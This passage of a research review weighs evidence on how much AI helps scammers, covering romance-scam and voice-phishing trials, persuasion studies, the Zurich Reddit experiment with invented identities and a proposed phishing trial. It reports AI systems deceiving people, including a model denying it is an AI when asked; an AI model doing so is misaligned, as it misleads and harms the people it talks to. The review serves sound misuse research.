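The compliance rates correspond to about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. The same 22 people dealt with both partners, so a test that treats them as two separate groups of 22 is wrong. The right test for paired yes-or-no answers is McNemar's, which ignores anyone who installed both apps or neither, because they provide no evidence about which partner was more persuasive.

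That leaves the people who obeyed only one partner. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have obeyed the human as the AI, like a coin that can land either way. When six people obeyed only the AI and none obeyed only the human, the p-value is the chance of six coins all landing the same way:

p = 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03

The result depends on how many people obeyed both partners, which the paper does not report. The table shows every possibility.

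| Obeyed both | Only the AI | Only the human | Neither | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. This is possible because some people will install software no matter who suggests it. But if the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect only about two of the four to obey both.

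Gressel and colleagues write that compliance with the AI was "significantly higher", but they give no counts, test or p-value. The p-value of 0.007 in their abstract is for trust. The published materials, which Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) describe in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, cover only a separate test of content filters, so readers cannot use them to check the claim. Publishing the four numbers in the correct row of the table would let readers check it without revealing anything about individuals.

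The trial was too small to confirm the AI's lead in compliance, but the lead is still plausible. It is large in every row, and trust scores were also higher for the AI. If the true compliance rates were 46% and 18%, a paired study would need roughly 35 to 50 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, depending on how many obeyed both partners. A study with separate groups would need about 90 in total.

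### What 145 insiders know

Gressel's team also interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The interviews cover things that a week-long trial with volunteers could not measure.

In one division of about 300 people at a scam operation in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, and the other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract presents the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, although it comes from that one division. Even so, the figure suggests that the trial simulated part of the work that most of the staff do.

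The workers also choose whom to pursue. They ask early on about jobs, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. The trial didn't screen volunteers this way, so real targets who reach the final stage may be much more compliant than the volunteers. The dropout made the trial more realistic in one respect, because a scammer would also have lost or abandoned people who stopped replying.

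The interviews also raise doubts about the trial's baseline. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their wording and draft replies. A syndicate deciding whether to automate would therefore be comparing an AI agent with a person who already has AI help, a comparison the trial didn't make. Such help might have made the trial's human partners more attentive and fluent, which would have reduced the agent's lead.

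None of the insiders reported an operation that had fully automated the line. They said that trafficked workers still cost less than commercial models. Some syndicates also collect ransoms for these workers, and Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the syndicates may not "yet feel forced to automate". An AI can therefore outperform a person in a trial and still be a bad investment for a criminal who pays that person almost nothing.

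Interviews have weaknesses of their own. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so those who escaped or left are probably overrepresented. Insiders who describe how they use ChatGPT also can't say how much less money they would have stolen without it.

The insiders also said that senior staff take over for the sinker, the last stage, often using the same account so that the victim notices no change. Gressel and colleagues expect AI to build the trust and people to keep handling the sinker. Their trial did not test that handover, because the partner who had built the trust also made the request. A victim might notice a sudden change in writing style when a person takes over from the AI.

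The trial also used models from early 2025. Anthropic told Greenberg that it has since added systems to detect fraud, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers reply that this test probably includes the request for money, which their method leaves to a person. In their recent tests, Claude Opus 5 never admitted to being an AI when simply asked, but it did when told that the deception was unethical.

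### Scams by telephone

Live calls are harder to study because a researcher can't check each sentence before the participant hears it. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by using invented secrets. The researchers recruited 240 people from a paid online panel to play the secretary of a fictitious company. Each participant took three live calls without knowing the caller was an AI. In one call, the AI tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number. The researchers ran four rounds of 60 people, with stronger instructions each time.

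| What the participants were told | Gave the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has already suffered scams by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The experiment shows that an AI could get secrets from some people in a deceptive phone conversation, even though they had just heard a warning. It doesn't estimate uplift, because no human scammers made calls for comparison. The rates may also be too high. The participants lost nothing by revealing an invented password, and those in the first round could reasonably have thought helping callers was their job. The researchers also excluded 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine, although a real scammer would have to count those calls as failures.

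Longer calls succeeded less often, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that this is because people have more time to notice the deception. But a reluctant person also makes a call longer by asking questions and refusing. Because the target helps decide when a call ends, researchers can't learn how a call's length affects its outcome just by comparing long and short calls.

A later experiment did include human voices. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults judge a recording or transcript of a scam call. According to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, they randomly assigned people to 37 conditions, with about 110 in each. Overall, 16.5% said they would comply with the AI's request or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36%, for a cloned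 voice that claimed to be a sister in distress.

Counting "unsure" as compliance raises these rates. Participants also listened to a call rather than taking part in one, so the experiment tests voices and stories more than the ability to converse. It does suggest that people can no longer recognize an AI by its voice. Participants correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time, but they also mistook human voices for AI 54% to 76% of the time. They tended to label both kinds of voice as AI and could hardly tell them apart (sensitivity, d′, was between about −0.2 and 0.4).

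The researchers estimate that a human caller paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the better AI voices would make $1 to $3 in profit. As with the romance scams, the comparison would be different for a syndicate that uses forced labour.

The closest experimental evidence on real calls and real money comes from lawful debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people behind on consumer loans, and included an experiment that randomly assigned borrowers to AI or human callers. The AI was substantially less effective at getting them to repay. The debts were real, so the callers did not need to deceive anyone, and newer AI callers may do better. But the borrowers had to pay with their own money, which nobody in the romance or phone-scam experiments did.

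The study also tested having people take over from the AI six days after a missed payment, which closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with people, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

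## Does changing an opinion show an ability to defraud?

Experiments on fraudulent conversations are rare and mostly small, so people who write about AI scams often cite experiments on persuasion, which are larger and easier to run. Some of these have produced striking results for AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI out-persuaded elite debaters, list scams among the possible uses of such systems. Their result applies to fraud only to the extent that winning an argument resembles defrauding someone.

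### Rating an opinion twice

In the usual experiment, researchers pay people from an online panel to rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants read an argument about the statement or discuss it in a text chat, then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

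In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the AI information about the participant added less than half a point on average, while telling it to supply facts and evidence added more than two. However, the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. The experiment had no human persuaders for comparison.

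An average shift also doesn't show how many people changed sides. A shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50. This matters for fraud because a target who feels slightly more inclined to pay but still refuses gives the scammer nothing. The experiment with debaters has a more useful figure, the share of people who switched. Among those who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

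### An average near zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 results on different scales, which the researchers converted to a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = (AI average − human average) ÷ standard deviation × correction for small samples

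The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ within each group, and the correction is close to 1 in large studies. If g is 0.2, the average person in the AI group scores higher than about 58% of people in the human group.

Across the 12 results, g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 and a p-value of 0.53. AI and humans were therefore about equally persuasive on average, but not necessarily in each result. If AI were more persuasive by 0.40 in six results and less persuasive by 0.36 in the other six, the average would also be 0.02.

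Hölbling and colleagues estimate that real differences between studies, rather than chance, account for 76% of the variation in results. Together with the sample sizes, this implies that the true value of g in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.25.

Hölbling and colleagues checked whether the AI model, the format (a conversation or a single message) or the subject explained these differences. None did so on its own, but a calculation that included all three explained 82% of the variation between studies. They warn that this calculation may be fitting noise, because it estimates six numbers from only 12 results.

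The three factors are also hard to separate in these studies. All five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 had results from both, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. In the combined calculation, the GPT-3 models appear more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

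The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about current models. It is even weaker evidence about fraud, because two of the 12 results are ratings of how persuasive a message seemed and only one, from a quiz, measures behaviour.

### Paid to mislead

The quiz experiment is the closest of the seven to deception for money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions and another 354 to act as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

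For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Some questions were ordinary trivia, and some paired a real answer with an invented one, such as a painting that does not exist. Others asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise.

Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and persuaders could earn more by getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer. Hackenburg and colleagues copied the persuaders' pay scheme for the random online workers in their own experiment, paying £12 an hour plus a £10 bonus to each of the most persuasive 10%. That bonus averages £1 per persuader, which is a weak incentive to try hard.

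| Outcome | Working alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed truthful advice | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed misleading advice | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers after truthful advice | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers after misleading advice | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude did better than the humans at both tasks. People followed its misleading advice 1.3 times as often as the humans', but that ratio understates the difference. People who worked alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so some who "followed" misleading advice would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Misleading advice from humans lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points compared with working alone, while Claude's lowered it by 15.1 points, nearly twice as much.

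The same experiment shows how much g can depend on the choice of standard deviation. Claude led by 7.6 points overall in getting people to choose the assigned answer. That is a g of 0.38 if the standard deviation is calculated from each person's average over ten questions, but about 0.16 if it is calculated from single answers.

Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each question after that, while the humans' success rate stayed the same. Most of the fall came from misleading advice. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims followed 60.5% of its later advice, compared with 72.6% for the others. These people may have been more sceptical from the start, but there was hardly any such gap among people with human partners. A scammer who talks to someone for weeks could face the same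 problem, though a scammer can tell the truth until the last day, while Claude had to mislead people on about half the questions.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested another model, DeepSeek v3. Its overall lead over humans was about 3 points and not statistically significant, although it did better than humans when giving misleading advice (34.7% against 28.2%). Because the follow-up had no human persuaders, the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, on the two types of question used in both experiments. Differences between the two groups of recruits could therefore explain the result. The paper was originally titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and the current title includes the word "when", which fits the evidence better.

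### Captive listeners

The human persuaders in the quiz averaged 14 words per question, while Claude averaged 70. Someone who types a sentence or two for a small bonus is a poor stand-in for a professional scammer, and unpaid volunteers may try even less.

AI's ability to write long replies quickly can be an advantage, but perhaps not the one a scammer needs. In the experiment with debaters, limiting the AI's speed and length removed its lead and cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted opinion change very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Making many plausible claims helps in a policy debate and might help sell a fake investment, but it would do little for a fake parcel notice, which contains almost nothing to argue about.

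Paying people to listen is a more serious problem. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with many of the features of commercial ones. They had 3,160 American voters use it for a month, then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation of the usual kind at the end.

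Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have moved about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

Part of the gap arose because only about half of the first group ever received an argument for the assigned side. Adjusting for this doubles the effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of 0.36. The rest may be due to the arguments themselves, since the sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. The hidden persuasion result shows how much an effect can depend on the study supplying a listener, but it doesn't estimate how well a scam would work, because Velez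 and colleagues told the chatbot to be discreet, whereas a scammer eventually has to ask for something.

Paying participants to talk can even reverse a comparison between AI and humans. Suppose an AI persuades 30% of the people who talk to it and a human persuades 20%, but 5% of strangers keep talking to the AI and 10% to the human. An experiment that paid everyone to talk would find the AI 50% more persuasive, even though the human would persuade 2% of all the strangers contacted and the AI 1.5%.

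Most experiments also measure opinions within minutes, and the effects fade. In the political chats of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Fading matters less for fraud than for elections because a scammer who gets the money during the conversation doesn't need the victim to believe the story next month, though it matters more in a scam that takes weeks.

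Finally, participants in some experiments know that they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell theirs, and they cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. That may be true of political arguments, which people can judge on their content, but it can hardly be true of a message from a supposed fiancé or bank employee, since the label would expose the lie.

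### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided several of these problems by testing AI on people who didn't know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the replies that changed their minds. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there, according to The Decoder.

Some of the accounts had invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had tailored comments using only broad social and demographic attributes. But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that their registered plan included instructions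 for the AI to use personal information. The researchers also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

A draft of the findings reported that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often people marked their view as changed. iAfrica also quotes the researchers as writing that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. That is weak evidence that nobody noticed, since people don't always voice their suspicions.

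The setting was more realistic than a paid chat because people cared enough about their opinions to post them, weren't paid to read the replies, and could ignore any comment. But unlike scam targets, they had asked strangers to change their minds.

The comparison with humans was much weaker. Ordinary commenters choose which posts to answer and may write a quick remark without much interest in persuading anyone, so outperforming them is more like outperforming generic spam than a skilled phisher. The invented identities are another confound, because a supposed trauma counsellor has an authority that an honest commenter may lack. The AI's lead could come from better writing, lying about who was speaking, or both. The lying is the most interesting part for a study of fraud, and a fair test would have compared the AI with people who were allowed to lie in the same way.

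Nobody on the forum had consented, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the wider project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

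After the experiment became public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The researchers then decided not to publish. The figure of three to six times still circulates, but without a published paper, outsiders cannot check the calculation or separate the comments that used false identities from the rest.

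### From opinions to money

Persuasion and fraud both depend on trust, can use tailoring, and are easier for someone who writes fluently. But these shared elements can work differently in each. Tailoring a political argument to someone's background adds little, because the argument is already about a subject they have just been asked to discuss. In phishing, a correct detail, such as the name of a current project, can be the reason someone believes the email.

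Fraud also involves a false identity, a target who is free to ignore the message, and an action that leaves the target worse off. Some persuasion experiments have come closer to testing such an action by asking people to do more than give a rating. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

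The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both correlations are weak, but with so few data points, the confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

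Among the individual strategies, giving people facts about the issue was one of the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of techniques. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it got signatures mostly from people who did. Fraud may resemble signing in this respect, because the best target for a fake investment is probably someone who already wants to invest and whose opinion hardly needs to change.

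Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations, using a £1 bonus that participants could keep or give to Save the Children. People gave about 15 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to professional fundraisers. The money was real, but it was a small windfall and the charity was genuine. AI did worse than people in the debt-collection study, where much more money was at stake. The higher stakes may not be the reason, because the AI in that study also spoke rather than wrote.

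The table shows which elements of fraud each experiment included.

| Experiment | False identity | Cost of complying | Free to ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political chats, 2025 | No | None | After two exchanges |
| Quiz | No, but false advice | Part of the quiz reward | Paid to take part |
| Petitions | No, but a hidden aim | Name and email address | Paid to take part |
| Charity appeal | No | Up to £1 | After two exchanges |
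| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | No, but a hidden aim | None | Mostly |
| Reddit | Yes | None | Yes |

No experiment in the table had all three elements. Combining results from different rows does not make up for this, because the elements may affect one another. A false identity that nobody questions in a discussion where no money is involved may attract much more scrutiny when it comes with a request for $5,000.

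Results may not even carry over from one subject to another. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on finance, public policy and health, it was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in one subject didn't reliably predict results in the others. The effect in health was smallest partly because the information cards used as the baseline were unusually persuasive in that study.

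In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30% of the AI's replies when it was told to use them and 9% when it was not. But the version told to use them was no better at changing people's opinions or behaviour on policy. Counting such tactics in a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

### Persuasion scores as a warning sign

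AI developers could still use persuasion scores as an early warning of a model's ability to defraud. A persuasion experiment harms almost nobody, and researchers can repeat it with each new model on enough people to detect small changes. The quiz shows that models can also persuade people of falsehoods, even when believing them costs people money. A model that gets much better at this has gained an ability that scammers want. A false warning would only waste money on further tests, while missing a real danger could cost much more.

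The main argument against relying on these scores is that they can change for reasons unrelated to fraud. A model may score higher because it includes more facts, which would help little in a fake parcel notice. A low score can also be falsely reassuring. A model that debates poorly may still write a convincing password-reset email, and one that refuses to argue for a political position may still write romance-scam messages in the voice of a lonely engineer. If the strategy that changes opinions most can also get the fewest signatures, the model that changes opinions most may not be the most dangerous.

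On balance, a sharp rise in a model's persuasion score is a good reason to test the model directly on requests that resemble fraud. The score is not an estimate of uplift, and developers should run those tests even when it is low. Researchers could check whether the score is useful even for this limited purpose by measuring the same models on both persuasion and a harmless imitation of fraud. If the true correlation between the two were 0.7, they would need about 14 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.5, they would need about 29.

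## What should a sound study do?

Researchers who want to test AI on fraud directly can draw on general advice about trials of AI. Most of that advice is about people who use AI to do a task, and parts of it don't suit research that has to deceive its participants.

### Lessons from other trials

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, who discussed 16 studies. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A sample of 110 would be far too small for most phishing questions. If 110 people were split evenly between two emails with true click rates of 10% and 6.8%, the experiment would detect the difference only about 9% of the time.

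The interviewees also described problems that a larger sample doesn't solve. AI models can change during a study. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests. Baselines shift too, because search engines and other everyday tools now include AI. Participants differ in their skill with AI, and a beginner who gets little from it today might get much more after six months of practice.

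People in the group without AI can also cheat by opening a chatbot at home. If one in five did so and benefited as much as the AI group, the measured advantage would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need over 50% more participants to detect it. The interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating after the study without penalty.

People can also be reluctant to work without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 30% to 50% of the software developers in its research had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so METR thinks its estimate of the benefit is too low. Someone asked to write phishing emails without AI might give up for the same reason.

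### Standards written for other research

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a fifth principle, transparency, to the four kinds of validity. Many of its 33 guidelines suit phishing research. For example, researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to, and report effects in their original units with confidence intervals. The framework is new, and its developers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following it improves research.

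Some of the framework's guidelines fit phishing studies badly. Under the framework, researchers who have no better estimate should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about 170 to 300 people per group at the recommended significance level. The difference between click rates of 10% and 6.8% is only about 0.12 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 2,000 people per group. The framework lists testing a single version of a treatment as a threat to validity, but no guideline covers how many messages to test.

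Another guideline tells researchers to inform participants that AI is involved, which would ruin most phishing experiments. Its only advice on deception is to get an ethics board's approval and explain the study afterwards. The framework also calls for researchers to publish all study materials, including AI prompts. In phishing research, that could give criminals a tested set of attacks.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that AI developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. These include the threat the test is meant to represent, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the results that would have changed the conclusion. The list measures how clearly developers report a test, so a bad test can still satisfy every item.

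*Principles and Guidelines* says STREAM explicitly excludes randomised trials, which is slightly too strong. STREAM's 28 items are for benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) also notes, but an appendix gives provisional advice on human trials. It tells researchers to report how they recruited people, what AI training they gave them, what they did to prevent cheating and what a small sample cannot show. This advice is useful for phishing research, but it doesn't cover deceiving participants.

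### Should these studies test hypotheses?

For new claims about the effects of AI, *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of p < 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. It gives three reasons: early results in a young field set precedents, researchers have many chances to make choices that favour a result, and decisions about releasing AI may depend on the findings.

Suppose researchers run 100 experiments, AI makes a real difference in ten of them, and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a significance threshold of 0.05, they can expect eight true findings and four or five false ones. If they lower the threshold to 0.005 and use samples large enough to keep the 80% chance, they can expect about one false finding for every 18 true ones.

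*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues instead that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". In its pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.52. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone else had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008, so a study of this size could not meet the stricter threshold.

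The Los Alamos researchers argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. In early sessions, for example, ChatGPT told volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. Errors like this suggest where safeguards might work, and a p-value would not have revealed them.

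Existing studies also differ in their use of statistical tests. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants reported no statistical tests, while an OpenAI trial with 100 participants corrected its tests for multiple comparisons.

Researchers have good reason to run a descriptive study instead of testing a hypothesis when each participant needs days of supervision in a laboratory. They have much less reason to do so for phishing emails, because sending another one costs almost nothing and clicks are easy to count. Researchers who claim that AI emails get more clicks should therefore test that claim. Descriptive studies are better suited to studying attackers at work. Watching people write with AI could show whether it saves them research, corrects their grammar or mostly produces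 drafts that they throw away. Descriptive studies also suit scam conversations that last for weeks, where samples are likely to stay small.

The two positions are also closer than they sound. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting chat logs and interviews, and the Los Alamos researchers agree that a larger study is better, all else being equal.

A strict threshold makes real effects easier to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference at a threshold of 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. That is a serious drawback when the effect endangers the public, so a result that misses the threshold should never count as evidence of safety. The framework allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A low p-value also doesn't rule out the possibility that the AI wrote one lucky draft, which could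 explain its lead with the eclipse email in Bethany's experiment.

### Randomising the attackers

Phishing experiments usually measure how targets respond, but uplift is how much AI helps the attacker. A two-stage study can use targets' responses to measure that help. Researchers first randomly assign people playing attackers to work with or without AI, then randomly assign targets to receive their messages. The difference in clicks between the two groups' messages shows how much access to AI helped the attackers, net of any benefit they lost by using it badly.

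*Creative Persuasion* (Rajivan and Gonzalez, 2018), which predates modern chatbots, describes a two-stage study. First, 105 paid online workers wrote eight phishing emails each. Then another 340 people each helped a fictional office manager sort her inbox, which contained ten of these emails and ten genuine ones. Each phishing email that qualified for testing went to five people.

Rajivan and Gonzalez paid writers bonuses based on how much text they changed and on a random draw meant to represent success with targets. This gave the writers a financial reason to edit heavily but none to write persuasively. A new study should pay writers according to how many targets click. It should also give writers with and without AI the same starting material, because the example email each writer received in the earlier study affected how persuasive that writer's emails were.

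Separating the stages also solves some of the problems that Paskov's interviewees described. People who use AI know they are using it, but the targets don't know how an email was written, so the targets' expectations about AI can't affect the result. The model has to stay the same only while people are writing, which might take a few days. Researchers can also reuse the emails written without AI, sending them to new targets alongside emails written with a later model, instead of repeating the whole first stage.

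The main weakness is that volunteers are not criminals. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers who study malicious actors have to use stand-ins with different motives and incentives. Researchers could recruit both novices and professional security testers and report each group's results separately, since AI may help one much more than the other.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because easier tasks leave little room to see an improvement. That would be a mistake in phishing research, because people wrote successful phishing emails long before AI, and a task at which they fail without it would exaggerate the uplift.

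### A model trial

The following trial would estimate how much one AI model helps novices write phishing emails.

The researchers recruit 100 writers with no background in security or marketing and prepare 50 premises, such as a survey about staff benefits. Two writers get each premise, and one of them, chosen at random, uses AI. Each writes one email for all staff and another for a particular profession. This produces 50 emails for each of the four combinations of AI access and tailoring.

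Every writer gets an hour, the same background information, the same example emails and the same small budget for tools. Those with AI use one named version of a model with fixed settings. The others work in a supervised room with a search engine whose AI features are switched off. The researchers record how long each email takes, because click rates don't measure speed, and someone who needs ten minutes per email could write six in the hour.

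If the model refuses to help, the writer still has to submit an email, which counts towards the AI group's result. If a writer gives up, the researchers send one of the example emails instead, as a real attacker might. A reviewer who doesn't know which emails involved AI checks them all and returns any that threaten people or impersonate a real person. The writers never learn the targets' names or send anything themselves.

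The targets are about 5,000 employees of several organisations. Their employers have told them that simulated attacks may arrive during the year and that they can opt out. The researchers randomly assign the emails within each organisation and profession. Each target gets one phishing email and, a few weeks earlier or later, a similar but genuine invitation, so that the researchers can check for general distrust of email.

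Before sending anything, the researchers publicly register the main outcome, which is the share of emails sent that get a click within seven days, excluding clicks by security software. They also record whether recipients report the email or start to type a password, without storing what they type. They state in advance what result would count against uplift. For example, if the whole 95% confidence interval for the AI group's lead is below 2 percentage points, they will conclude that the model gave these novices little help.

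An ethics board and staff representatives approve the plan, and employers never learn who clicked. At the end, everyone gets an explanation, someone to contact and a chance to withdraw their data.

In a sound study, the researchers publish the results for each email, the analysis code and the model version. They give the full emails and prompts only to an independent body, which checks them and publishes a statement. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this arrangement for hazardous details of chemical and biological tests. It would let outsiders trust the results without giving criminals the emails, although the study would be marked down under a strict reading of *Principles and Guidelines* for not sharing everything.

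### How many people it needs

Suppose the true click rates are 10% with AI and 6.8% without. These are close to the rates that Czybik and colleagues recorded for the AI's tailored and generic emails among comparable people. If chance differences between recipients were the only concern, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the click rates, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a significance threshold of 0.05, a is 1.96 and each group needs about 1,180 people. For a threshold of 0.005, a is 2.81 and each group needs about 2,000.

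The trial needs more people than that because some writers are better than others. In Bethany's experiment, the AI's lead had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across three topics, which would correspond to about 1.5 points for each author. Novices probably vary more, so the next table assumes 2 points.

| Writers per group | Recipients per group, p < 0.05 | Recipients per group, p < 0.005 |
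|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 10 | 3,040 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 1,700 | 4,150 |
| 50 | 1,340 | 2,520 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 2,230 |
| No variation between writers | 1,180 | 2,000 |

With 50 writers per group, the trial needs 2,520 recipients per group at the stricter threshold, or about 5,040 in total, roughly 50 times as many as in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Each of the 200 emails goes to about 25 people, so an employee who warns colleagues about one email affects only a small part of the result.

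These numbers hold only if writers with and without AI get the same premises. If the researchers didn't match the premises, and click rates varied as much between premises as they did between topics in Bethany's experiment, 50 writers per group would be too few, no matter how many people received the emails.

A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting that AI helps more with tailored emails than with generic ones only if the two benefits differed by about 6.4 points, twice the overall effect. If half of those who clicked went on to type a password, making password entry the main outcome would roughly double the number of recipients needed.

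### What to report

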